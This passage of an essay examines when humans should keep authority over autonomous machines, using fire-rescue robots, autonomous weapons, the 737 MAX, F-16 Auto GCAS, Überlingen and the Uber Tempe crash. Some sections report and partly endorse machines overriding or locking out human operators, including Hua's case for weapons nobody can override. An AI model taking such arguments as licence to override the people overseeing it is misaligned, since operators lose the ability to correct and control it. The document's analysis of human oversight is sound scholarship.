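It matters that the check is independent. If the commander only looks at the robot's thermal image, she may catch one mistake in ten instead of eight in ten. The left side then falls to 0.002, and the check loses more lives than it saves. She needs another source of information, such as a roll call at the gate. Irreversibility matters for the same reason. If the robot wrongly closes a valve and someone can open it again without harm, *L* is close to zero and the check does not justify letting the fire burn for another minute.

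One valid objection is that waiting can be irreversible too, which is why the formula includes the delay. Doing nothing while a fire spreads, for example, is not always the cautious choice.

A harder objection is that the second judge need not be human. Another system with its own sensors might be just as independent, and faster. The premises don't rule this out, so the argument supports using a person only where she has information the machines lack or makes different mistakes.

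The calculation also requires *p*, which people often will not know. The check in this example does more harm than good if the robot misses people only once in a thousand cases, but it would be worth a half-hour delay if the robot misses them once in ten.

### Decisions that call for someone who understands them

The argument from dignity does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes:

1. Some decisions, such as killing someone or choosing whom to rescue first, settle whether a particular person lives.
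2. That person has a claim to a decision by someone who grasps what is at stake.
3. No machine grasps this.
4. So a human should make these decisions.

Sparrow argues that the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for killing him, because otherwise we treat him like vermin. He adds that the enemy's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why he died. Sparrow makes the same objection to anti-personnel mines, since nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill.

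Purves, Jenkins and Strawser go further. As *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* reports, they hold that nobody can turn moral reasoning into a set of rules and that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons. The article rejects this argument and Sparrow's as resting on an incoherent idea, and finds nothing wrong in principle with such weapons. Wood likewise denies that machines decide anything, arguing that they carry out processes that people set in motion. He is probably right about current machines, but that does not answer the complaint, because it may still matter whether those people gave any thought to the person the process kills.

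It is harder to say what the victim gains from a human decision. A soldier may kill out of revenge, fully understanding what he is doing, and an artillery crew may never see the people it kills. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, anyone who defends human control on grounds of dignity has to explain why it is more respectful to let human soldiers kill the additional victims. Perhaps someone can do this for killing, but the argument is much less plausible for rescue, where the casualty mainly wants to get out.

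For rescue, a weaker version of the argument is better. Suppose a robot that has lost its link to the fire brigade finds two casualties on a staircase and can drag only one of them out before the roof falls in. People who understand what is at stake can still have made the choice beforehand, by writing a rule such as "take the nearest first". But if the robot learned its priorities from records of past rescues, it may have learned to prefer people who are light enough to drag quickly, a rule that nobody chose and nobody would defend. This matters for legitimacy because a fire brigade acts for a community, whose members can read a written rule and object to it but can hardly object to a preference that nobody knows the robot has.

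Having a person present does not guarantee that she understands what she is deciding. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that AI targeting systems limit the operator's capacity for moral judgement. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aimed to make finding, identifying and engaging targets three times faster. The software presents a list of "objects of interest", and the operator chooses from it. If she has to choose at the machine's speed, requiring a human decision no longer serves its purpose.

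### When human control makes things worse

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, challenges the assumption that more human control makes it easier to comply with the law of war. Hua is concerned with future weapons that keep learning in use, and argues roughly as follows:

1. The law of war requires constant care to spare civilians.
2. A learning weapon may one day be better than people at judging which attack will harm fewer civilians.
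3. A human who cannot follow its reasoning will sometimes override it when it is right.
4. In such cases, constant care may require that nobody can override it.

In Hua's example, a weapon plans a strike that would kill ten civilians. Because the situation resembles a familiar one, the supervisor switches to a second target that looks more lawful, but the resemblance is misleading and the result is worse. (The article gives "less than ten" deaths for the second target. This must be a slip, since the argument only works if the number is more than ten.) Hua calls this "reverse automation bias", the tendency to intervene because a machine's choice seems odd.

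The evidence that a machine's odd choices can be good comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and discovered strategies that people had not considered. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike war. After a weapon strikes one target, nobody can observe how many people would have died if it had struck a different one. Hua also concedes that a learning system for every eventuality might need "impossibly" large data sets.

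The example is persuasive mainly because Hua stipulates that the machine is right. The supervisor knows only that the machine has picked a strange target, which is also what she would see if it had malfunctioned. An army would need evidence that the weapon's strange choices are usually better than hers before taking away her override. Peter Margulies, a legal scholar whom Hua discusses, similarly calls it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or adds to the risk. He would keep people's ability to intervene, but would not require them to use it where the machine does as well or better.

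Hua proposes replacing human control with predictability. Following another legal scholar, Alan Schuller, Hua would allow a weapon if it is reasonably predictable that it will comply with the law. Hua adds that its makers should optimise compliance where feasible and test the weapon with different operators to find out who trusts it too much and who interferes too often. Hua also describes learning weapons as hard to predict. This is compatible with the proposal, because a weapon could be unpredictable in its tactics and still reliably avoid civilians. But its makers would have to show this, and show it again as the weapon learns. Hua concludes that whether human control helps depends on the case.

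### Lives that machines could save

Machines can also save lives by keeping people out of danger or by making fewer mistakes than humans do. Simpson and Müller add the condition that this benefit must not come at the expense of bystanders. Their example is a population of 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which amounts to 40 expected deaths.

| Policy | What changes | Expected deaths |
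|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people's risk falls to 1 in 19 million; 1 million people's rises to 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people's risk falls to zero; the rest's falls to 1 in 1 million | 10 |

Simpson and Müller object to policy F because, although it saves more lives than E, it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that others are safer. They accept G, at least where the same benefit can't be shared equally, because it leaves everyone safer than before. By this standard, an army may use robots to protect its soldiers only if enemy civilians also face less risk than they would from an all-human force. The army must also make that risk as low as is technically feasible. Simpson and Müller expect some robots to meet this standard, although they call it a "deep and difficult question" whether robots are likely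 to pose less risk to civilians than human soldiers do.

The test also applies to civil machines. A driverless lorry fails it if it protects the driver but endangers cyclists more than human drivers do. An undersea robot that replaces a diver passes easily, because hardly anyone else is nearby to be harmed. Removing the crew does not by itself make a machine safer for others, since an unmanned aircraft can still crash and hurt people on the ground. Calvert and colleagues cite older research, from 2013 and 2014, in which unmanned aircraft had about 100 times the accident rate of piloted general aircraft. They blame poor control systems and interfaces.

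Sometimes no competent human is available. Matthias discusses software for detecting lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. He points out that nobody would need the software if every machine could have an expert beside it. If only a specialist may make the diagnosis, patients in these places will go undiagnosed.

### The operator who takes the blame

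A rule that keeps a decision human can also hurt the person who makes it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents with complex automated systems and their media coverage. She found that responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, notes in its description of Elish's work that this can happen by accident or by intention. A newspaper column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots, and the safety driver in Uber's test car.

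Surveys support part of this. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* describes experiments in which people read about an autonomous system that caused a death or a bankruptcy, and in some versions a human could override the system. For robotic surgery, X-ray reading and financial decisions, participants blamed the manufacturer or hospital more than the operator, but an override reduced the blame on the manufacturer or hospital. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed whichever had broken a norm, the human or the machine, and that blaming one reduced the blame on the other.

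The survey participants read a short story about an accident that told them who did what. After a real accident, the company may hold most of the evidence. The surveys therefore do not refute Elish, though they suggest that people are less inclined to single out the operator for blame when they have the facts.

Elish's point counts against giving someone a title without power, but not against relying on a commander who has the time, information and authority to stop a robot. It also means that a company can benefit from adding a human who makes nothing safer, and a regulator makes this easy by only asking whether there is a human in the loop.

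### What each argument covers

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which those rules take effect. A person can be in one loop and not the other, so anyone arguing for human authority has to specify which decision they mean: an individual action, the plan and limits of a mission, or whether to deploy the machine at all.

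| Argument | Individual actions | The mission | The decision to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Adds little if the person relies on the machine's information | Someone must accept the risk of this use | Main target: someone must know the risk and be free to refuse |
| Novelty | Covers actions in new conditions, if a person can judge them better | Main target: keep the machine within tested conditions | Rules out places where nobody can set such limits |
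| Irreversibility | Main target, where an independent check is worth its delay | Covers choices that people must make in advance because a check would be too slow | Applies if nobody can undo the deployment itself |
| Dignity | Covers killing, if the strong version is right | Covers priorities for rescue | Rules out machines whose priorities nobody has chosen |
| Hua's argument | Against approval or override that makes compliance worse | Leaves limits to people | Leaves design, testing and approval to people |
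| Sparing lives | Does not settle who should make a given choice | Favours machines where bystanders' risk falls too | Main target |
| Moral crumple zone | Against approval without real power | Against responsibility for limits someone else set | Supports holding those who deploy the machine to account |

Responsibility is a rather weak reason to have a human approve every action, though people often cite it. Irreversibility and dignity are stronger reasons, but only for a small number of actions. At the burning plant, they give the commander a reason to keep the decision to flood the hall, but much less reason to approve where the robot points its camera.

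## Who has the last word when human and machine disagree

Suppose the incident commander has the final say on whether to flood the burning hall. The robot reports that the hall is empty, but two technicians are missing from the roll call at the gate, so she refuses to flood it. Most people would want her refusal to stand. They may be less sure that she should have the last word if she orders the robot to drive forward and its sensors detect a hole she cannot see, or if she has fainted.

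### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Engineers who design cars that share the driving with a person separate four things that "being in charge" can mean:

- Ability: having the means to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out. Time and tools count as well as skill.
- Authority: being allowed to do so.
- Control: actually influencing what happens.
- Responsibility: having a duty beforehand and answering for the result afterwards. A machine's share falls on the people behind it, such as its developers.

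A driver who has fallen asleep still has authority and responsibility, but no ability and no control.

The same engineers propose that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. This consistency rule matches Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property. Under this rule, a driver who has no time to brake should not have sole authority over the brakes. In HAVEit, an EU research project on highly automated cars, the car could therefore brake by itself in an emergency. But the driver could still take back control even then, when she was least able to use it. The designers knew this broke their own rule, but accepted it because the law required that drivers always be able to override the car.

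The rule is more useful when a company assigns duties in advance than during a dispute. If a pilot and a computer disagree about whether the aircraft is about to stall, each has some ability to judge this, and perhaps nobody in the cockpit knows which is right.

### Six separate powers

A person with authority over a machine may hold any of these powers:

1. Setting the mission: she decides what the machine should do and within what limits.
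2. Approving: the machine waits until she says yes.
3. Vetoing: the machine goes ahead unless she says no.
4. Overriding: she replaces the machine's action with her own while it keeps running.
5. Stopping: she ends its activity.
6. Changing the system: she alters its software, its settings or what it has learned.

A person can have one kind of authority over a machine without having the others. A passenger in a driverless taxi sets the mission by typing an address, and may have a stop button, but she cannot steer. A control room employee may be able to approve a detour but not to brake the car. An engineer can change how the whole fleet drives, but not in time to affect a car that is already approaching a cyclist.

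Human approval and human veto look alike until the radio link fails, when a robot that needs approval waits and one that is only subject to a veto carries on.

### The claim that humans should always win

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, quote the usual principle that "the human must have final authority over the automation" and argue that whether it is correct depends on the context. The principle remains popular. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes deferring to people among its 14 rules of thumb for designers. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) goes further in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), asking that pilots be able to take full control whenever they want, without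 needing "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength".

Aviation has the richest record of conflicts between people and automatic systems, but the systems in the cases below followed fixed rules written by programmers and did not learn. The cases are still good evidence about how to divide powers, what crews need to know, and what happens when a sensor is wrong. They are weaker evidence about whether testing can establish what a learning system will do, because a learned model has no short list of rules to check.

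Developers are now testing learned systems on the same kind of aircraft. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on a crewed test jet, as Army Recognition reported. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes flight tests of F-16s modified to carry AI, with a human on the loop.

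### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor indicated the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

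On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta:

1. From take-off, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column, and other alerts appeared.
2. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds.
3. The captain raised it again with the electric trim switches on his control column.
4. About five seconds after he let go of the switches, MCAS started again.

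The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off the same software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

In principle, the pilots had the last word. They could override MCAS with the trim switches, which worked each time, or stop it with two cut-out switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor. A different crew had used the cut-out switches on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before and landed safely. But pulling back on the column, which interrupts nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not interrupt MCAS.

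The Lion Air pilots could not have known this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. Boeing expected crews to treat any MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a checklist. By the time of the second crash, it had sent airlines a bulletin pointing to that checklist. The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-out switches, but these also disabled the electric trim they needed to undo what MCAS had already done, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. When the electric trim was back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

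A rule that pilots must have final authority would not have ruled out the original MCAS design, because pilots already had that authority. IFALPA's wording is better, because turning the manual trim wheel took exceptional strength and diagnosing the fault took exceptional alertness. Boeing's later fix mostly limited what MCAS could do. The system now compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

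### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

The strongest evidence against always giving the human the last word comes from fighter jets. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map, projects its path, and checks whether that path meets the ground. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

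Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor called "Two recover" over the radio. He was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the jet righted itself and climbed.

A warning could not have saved him. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that a 2005–06 review found the rate of such crashes unchanged, even though the military had added numerous ground-warning systems. Disoriented pilots may react wrongly to a warning, and pilots turn off devices that give too many false alarms.

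Pilots would also have turned off a system that took control too early. To find out how early was too early, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rate their anxiety. The limit was about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground. Earlier work had measured height above the ground instead, but the time limit is roughly the same for all aircraft because the calculation already includes how sharply each one can climb.

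The designers also ranked the system's duties. Its first duty is to do no harm, its second is not to interfere with the mission, and its third is to prevent collisions. Shapiro reports that in tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure.

Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, cited in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same figures but refers to June 2019 as being in the future, so the count may be outdated. It still exceeds the ten lives the Air Force expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service. Israel is about to install the system, and the US Navy plans to install it on two types of jet, Aviation Week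 reports.

A pilot who disagrees with the system can switch it off at any time, with a paddle on the control stick or by pushing the stick hard enough. He can also pull up harder, but he cannot control roll or yaw during the manoeuvre. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, explains in a passage reproduced by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, that an override in the wrong direction lasting just 0.3 seconds used up hundreds of feet of extra height in tests. The designers locked the pilot out of roll and yaw for this reason.

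The system waits until almost any alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it mostly makes the decision that an unconscious or disoriented pilot failed to make, which isn't quite the same as overruling human judgement. That may explain why its users accept so much automation. On the ten-level scale, where 10 is full automation, Niedober and colleagues found that 80% of 15 engineers and 65% of the test pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human. These respondents had worked on the system, so other pilots might be less keen.

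### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later TCAS, the collision-avoidance device on each aircraft, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction and did not know what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

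The TCAS instructions were correct and drew on information the controller lacked. The two devices had exchanged signals so that one crew would climb and the other descend. This works only if both crews comply, and the rules at the time were unclear about whether to obey TCAS or the controller. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001. Under international rules, pilots are now to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

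The Überlingen collision shows that people who receive instructions from two sources need to know which takes priority, and that in collision avoidance the device should come first. People often cite the accident as proof that machines should overrule humans, but TCAS only gave advice, and the pilots flew the aircraft throughout.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Airbus and Boeing disagree about how strictly a computer should limit what a pilot can do. On Airbus aircraft since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers normally keep the aircraft within set limits however hard the pilot moves the stick. The A320's limits include 67 degrees of bank and 2.5 g. On Boeing's 777, the controls resist when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can overcome that resistance by pushing harder.

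A hard limit lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest safe climb at once. With a soft limit, he has to judge how far he can go, but he can also damage the aircraft on purpose to save it. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 recovered from a dive of about 30,000 feet over the Pacific by pulling roughly 5 g. The aircraft was badly bent but landed, and nobody knows whether 2.5 g would have been enough to recover.

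Hard limits also depend on sensors. In 2008, false data made the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 push the nose down twice during level flight. The captain pulled back, but at first the aircraft did not respond, and more than 100 people were injured. When the computers detect unreliable data, they drop some of the limits, but this can also be dangerous. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330, the stall protection was lost, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic.

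Neither design is clearly safer on this evidence. Hard limits suit cases where the computer's information is good and the pilot is likely to misjudge the limit, while soft limits let the pilot override the computer when its information is bad.

### Warning a driver or acting for her

Inagaki and Sheridan work through the same choice for cars. Suppose the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does not react. A warning prevents the crash with probability

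*d* × *n* × *r*

where *d* is the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the chance that it notices the driver's inaction, and *r* the chance that she responds properly to the warning. If the computer brakes by itself, *r* drops out. With invented values of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.8, a warning prevents 78% of the crashes and automatic braking prevents 98%.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting the machine take over is "indispensable", which is more than the formula proves, because it covers only dangerous situations and most situations are safe. Suppose danger with an inattentive driver occurs once in 10,000 situations, and the computer wrongly detects danger in one safe situation in 1,000. It will then intervene wrongly about ten times for each crash it prevents. False warnings at that rate are annoying, but ten sudden stops may cause a rear-end collision, as Inagaki and Sheridan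 point out. If the computer is wrong only once in a million safe situations, there is one needless stop for about every hundred crashes prevented, and the case for automatic braking is much stronger.

When a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car, hard protection ignores her steering, while soft protection stiffens the wheel but lets her turn it with more force. In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though hard protection prevented more accidents than a warning did. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so false alarms cannot explain the drivers' reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suspect that people welcome a machine that steps in when they have failed to act, but resist being stopped from doing something they want to do.

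### When a machine may overrule a person

These cases support letting a machine overrule a person under four conditions.

A system that can override a person should have a narrow function. Auto GCAS performs one manoeuvre to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, so engineers could test it thoroughly and pilots know what to expect. Testing and predicting such a system is harder, but still possible, when it uses a learned model. For example, the model could recognise people in front of a robot while a fixed rule applies the brakes.

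The threat has to be clear, meaning that false interventions must be rare compared with real dangers. How rare depends on how much harm a mistake can do. An unnecessary climb at altitude is usually harmless, whereas MCAS could crash an aircraft because of one faulty sensor.

There must also be no time for the person to decide. If she has time, a warning is better, because she may have information that the machine lacks.

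Finally, the person needs to know that the function exists and be able to switch it off beforehand. A pilot can judge calmly on the ground whether he wants the protection, but once disoriented in flight he may be certain and wrong. A switch that also works during the manoeuvre, like the F-16's paddle, is a sensible safeguard against malfunctions. If engineers retrain a learned model overnight without telling the pilot, his earlier decision to leave it on applied to a different system.

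| System | Narrow function | Clear threat | No time | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and pilots know about it |
| Original MCAS | Yes, but it kept repeating | No: one sensor | No: the struggle lasted minutes | Yes, but it also cut the electric trim |
| Airbus hard limits | Yes | Only with good sensor data | Often | Only by an abnormal procedure |
| Robot that floods the hall | Yes | No: it can miss people | No | Depends on the design |

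The robot in the burning hall should therefore accept the commander's refusal, since she has time to check the roll call. But it may brake at the edge of a hole even after she has told it to drive on, as long as she can turn this protection off when she knows the hole is only a puddle.

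## Whether a person can intervene in time

The incident commander at the burning hall has time to use her authority, but a supervisor with six seconds to respond may not, even if she has the same authority. Engineers can estimate beforehand whether a person will have enough time to intervene, but they have to account for how months of watching a reliable machine can make her less attentive and slower to respond.

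### The time margin

The time margin is the time from the first detectable sign of trouble to the harm, minus the time a person needs to intervene:

*M* = *T* − (*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* + *l*)

Here *T* is the time available. The person needs time to notice (*n*), understand (*u*), decide (*d*) and act (*a*), and the link between her and the machine adds a delay (*l*). If *M* is negative, she cannot prevent the harm.

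Suppose a ground robot in the burning plant drives at 1 metre per second towards an open shaft, and its camera first shows the edge from 12 metres away. That gives *T* = 12 seconds. The operator sits in a control vehicle outside. She takes 3 seconds to notice the dark patch, 2 to understand that it is a shaft and not a shadow, 1 to decide and 1.5 to press the stop button. The picture and the command together spend 1 second on the link, and the robot stops almost at once. She needs 8.5 seconds, so the margin is 3.5 seconds. (All these numbers are invented.)

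If the operator was looking at another robot's picture, she may take 8 seconds to notice instead of 3. The margin is then −1.5 seconds, and the robot falls in. Eliminating the link delay would gain only one second, so the robot would still fall in. Halving the robot's speed would double *T* and leave the distracted operator 10.5 seconds to spare.

On land, the communication link usually accounts for the smallest part of the delay before a person can intervene. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven US companies that develop self-driving vehicles, found average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. A car at 30 mph travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, but a person may need several seconds to understand the scene.

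The human items vary much more. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and after practice, and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a simulator took from about 2 to about 26 seconds to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. A design that allows only the average time gives slower drivers too little. Drivers may also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation.

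### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The best-documented case is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car drove itself along a mapped route while an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

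| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve; an attentive driver could now see her |
| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second |
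| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The lower figure looks cautious. At 44 mph, with the braking rate that police measured at the site, the car needs about 70 feet to stop, so a driver who saw her on leaving the curve, 243 feet away, could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking hard. Someone watching the road therefore had slightly more time than needed to stop, but someone who looked up one second before impact had too little.

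The driver was streaming a television show. During the half-hour or so in which the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down. It is easy to stop there and blame her, but Uber had arranged things so that her attention was nearly the only protection left:

- The software held back hard braking for a second because Uber feared false alarms, and it gave the driver no alert when that second began.
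- If the hardest braking it was allowed could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.
- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, since the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.
- About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.
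- Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

The computer had been tracking something in the road for more than five seconds before it sounded an alarm. Alerting the driver at first detection would have given her far more time, but a system that did this would also raise many false alarms. Uber's later changes mostly avoided this dilemma by relying less on the driver. The software now keeps an object's history when its classification changes, accounts for people crossing outside crosswalks, and brakes even when braking can only reduce the damage. When Uber ran the new version on data from the crash, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

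### Why supervisors of reliable machines fail

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer automates a task because people are unreliable at it, then leaves a person to monitor the automation and handle whatever the designer could not automate. People are bad at monitoring, and Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even motivated observers could not keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

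The NTSB, reviewing studies of industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, reports that people detect failures less often in systems that seldom fail, which it calls "automation complacency". Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and a driver who expects the next trip to be like the earlier ones will nearly always be right.

Operators' skills also fade. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator needs unusual skill when she takes over, because something has gone wrong, yet she is out of practice because the machine does the routine work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients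 in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Still, a fall of that size within months is worrying for anyone who relies on a human backup.

The third failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Qazi and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For one group all the advice was sound, while for the other it contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors could ignore the advice, and all of them had taken a course on using such systems. The group given faulty advice scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the other group. The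 doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, so having only seconds to decide does not explain the result.

Inattention reduces the margin because people take longer to notice a problem, and lost skill reduces it because they take longer to understand the problem and act. Automation bias can worsen a decision without delaying it, so it is hard to detect by measuring response times.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, suggests how general this is. On average, people working with an AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in tasks that required a decision. Combining the two tended to help where people alone outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI alone outperformed people. Qazi and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, and training did not protect the doctors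 in it.

A safety supervisor is there to catch rare catastrophic errors, whereas the meta-analysis measures average performance, so it does not show that supervisors are useless. A supervisor who makes ordinary results slightly worse may still be worth having if she prevents one explosion. But to do so she must catch the rare error, and inattention and automation bias make that difficult.

### Three minutes in Iraq

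More time does not always help. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down a British and an American aircraft. Fox News reported that three aircrew died. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. The Patriot classifies what its radar detects by criteria that people programmed, so it is not a learning system, but its operators faced the same problem as anyone who has to judge a machine's classification.

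On 22 March a British Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait when a battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft was destroyed three minutes later, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That is a long time compared with Tempe, and enough for a person to notice a symbol on a screen, decide and act.

The crew had no way to find out that the symbol was wrong. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the Tornado's identification system, which should have marked the aircraft as friendly, had failed, according to the British government's statement in Hansard (2004). It also found that the battery's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad and that the crew followed its rules for self-defence. The Ministry of Defence summary adds the crew's training and the battery's autonomous operation to the contributory factors.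 "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working on its own, not that it fired without people. Its newly trained operators fired the missile while vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, FlightGlobal reports.

In the formula, *u* had no upper limit. The crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, and they could have watched the screen for ten minutes without learning anything more. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, likewise counts information alongside time and authority.

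The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, according to a summary reported by SpaceNews. This advice seems incomplete, since in the Tornado case people were already in the loop and fired. A bigger role for operators would have helped only if the military had also fixed the other problems the board found, which were poor identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The board called the poor identification "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

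### How many machines one person can supervise

So far one person has watched one machine. Companies would like her to watch many, and a simple formula from research on human–robot teams estimates how many she can manage:

*N* = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to deal with it before she can leave it alone again. If each robot runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of her time, she can handle *N* = 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots. While the first robot works unattended for 10 minutes, she has time to serve the other five.

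This only works if the robots' requests arrive one at a time. If all six send requests at once, the operator deals with the first immediately and the last waits 10 minutes. The formula describes a steady workload, but emergencies tend to produce simultaneous requests because one fire or power cut affects every machine nearby. The wait also reduces the time margin, since no one is looking at the last robot for those 10 minutes.

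The formula also leaves out the effort of switching between robots. If she needs an extra minute to work out what each robot has been doing, interaction time rises to 3 minutes and *N* falls to 4.

### The San Francisco blackout

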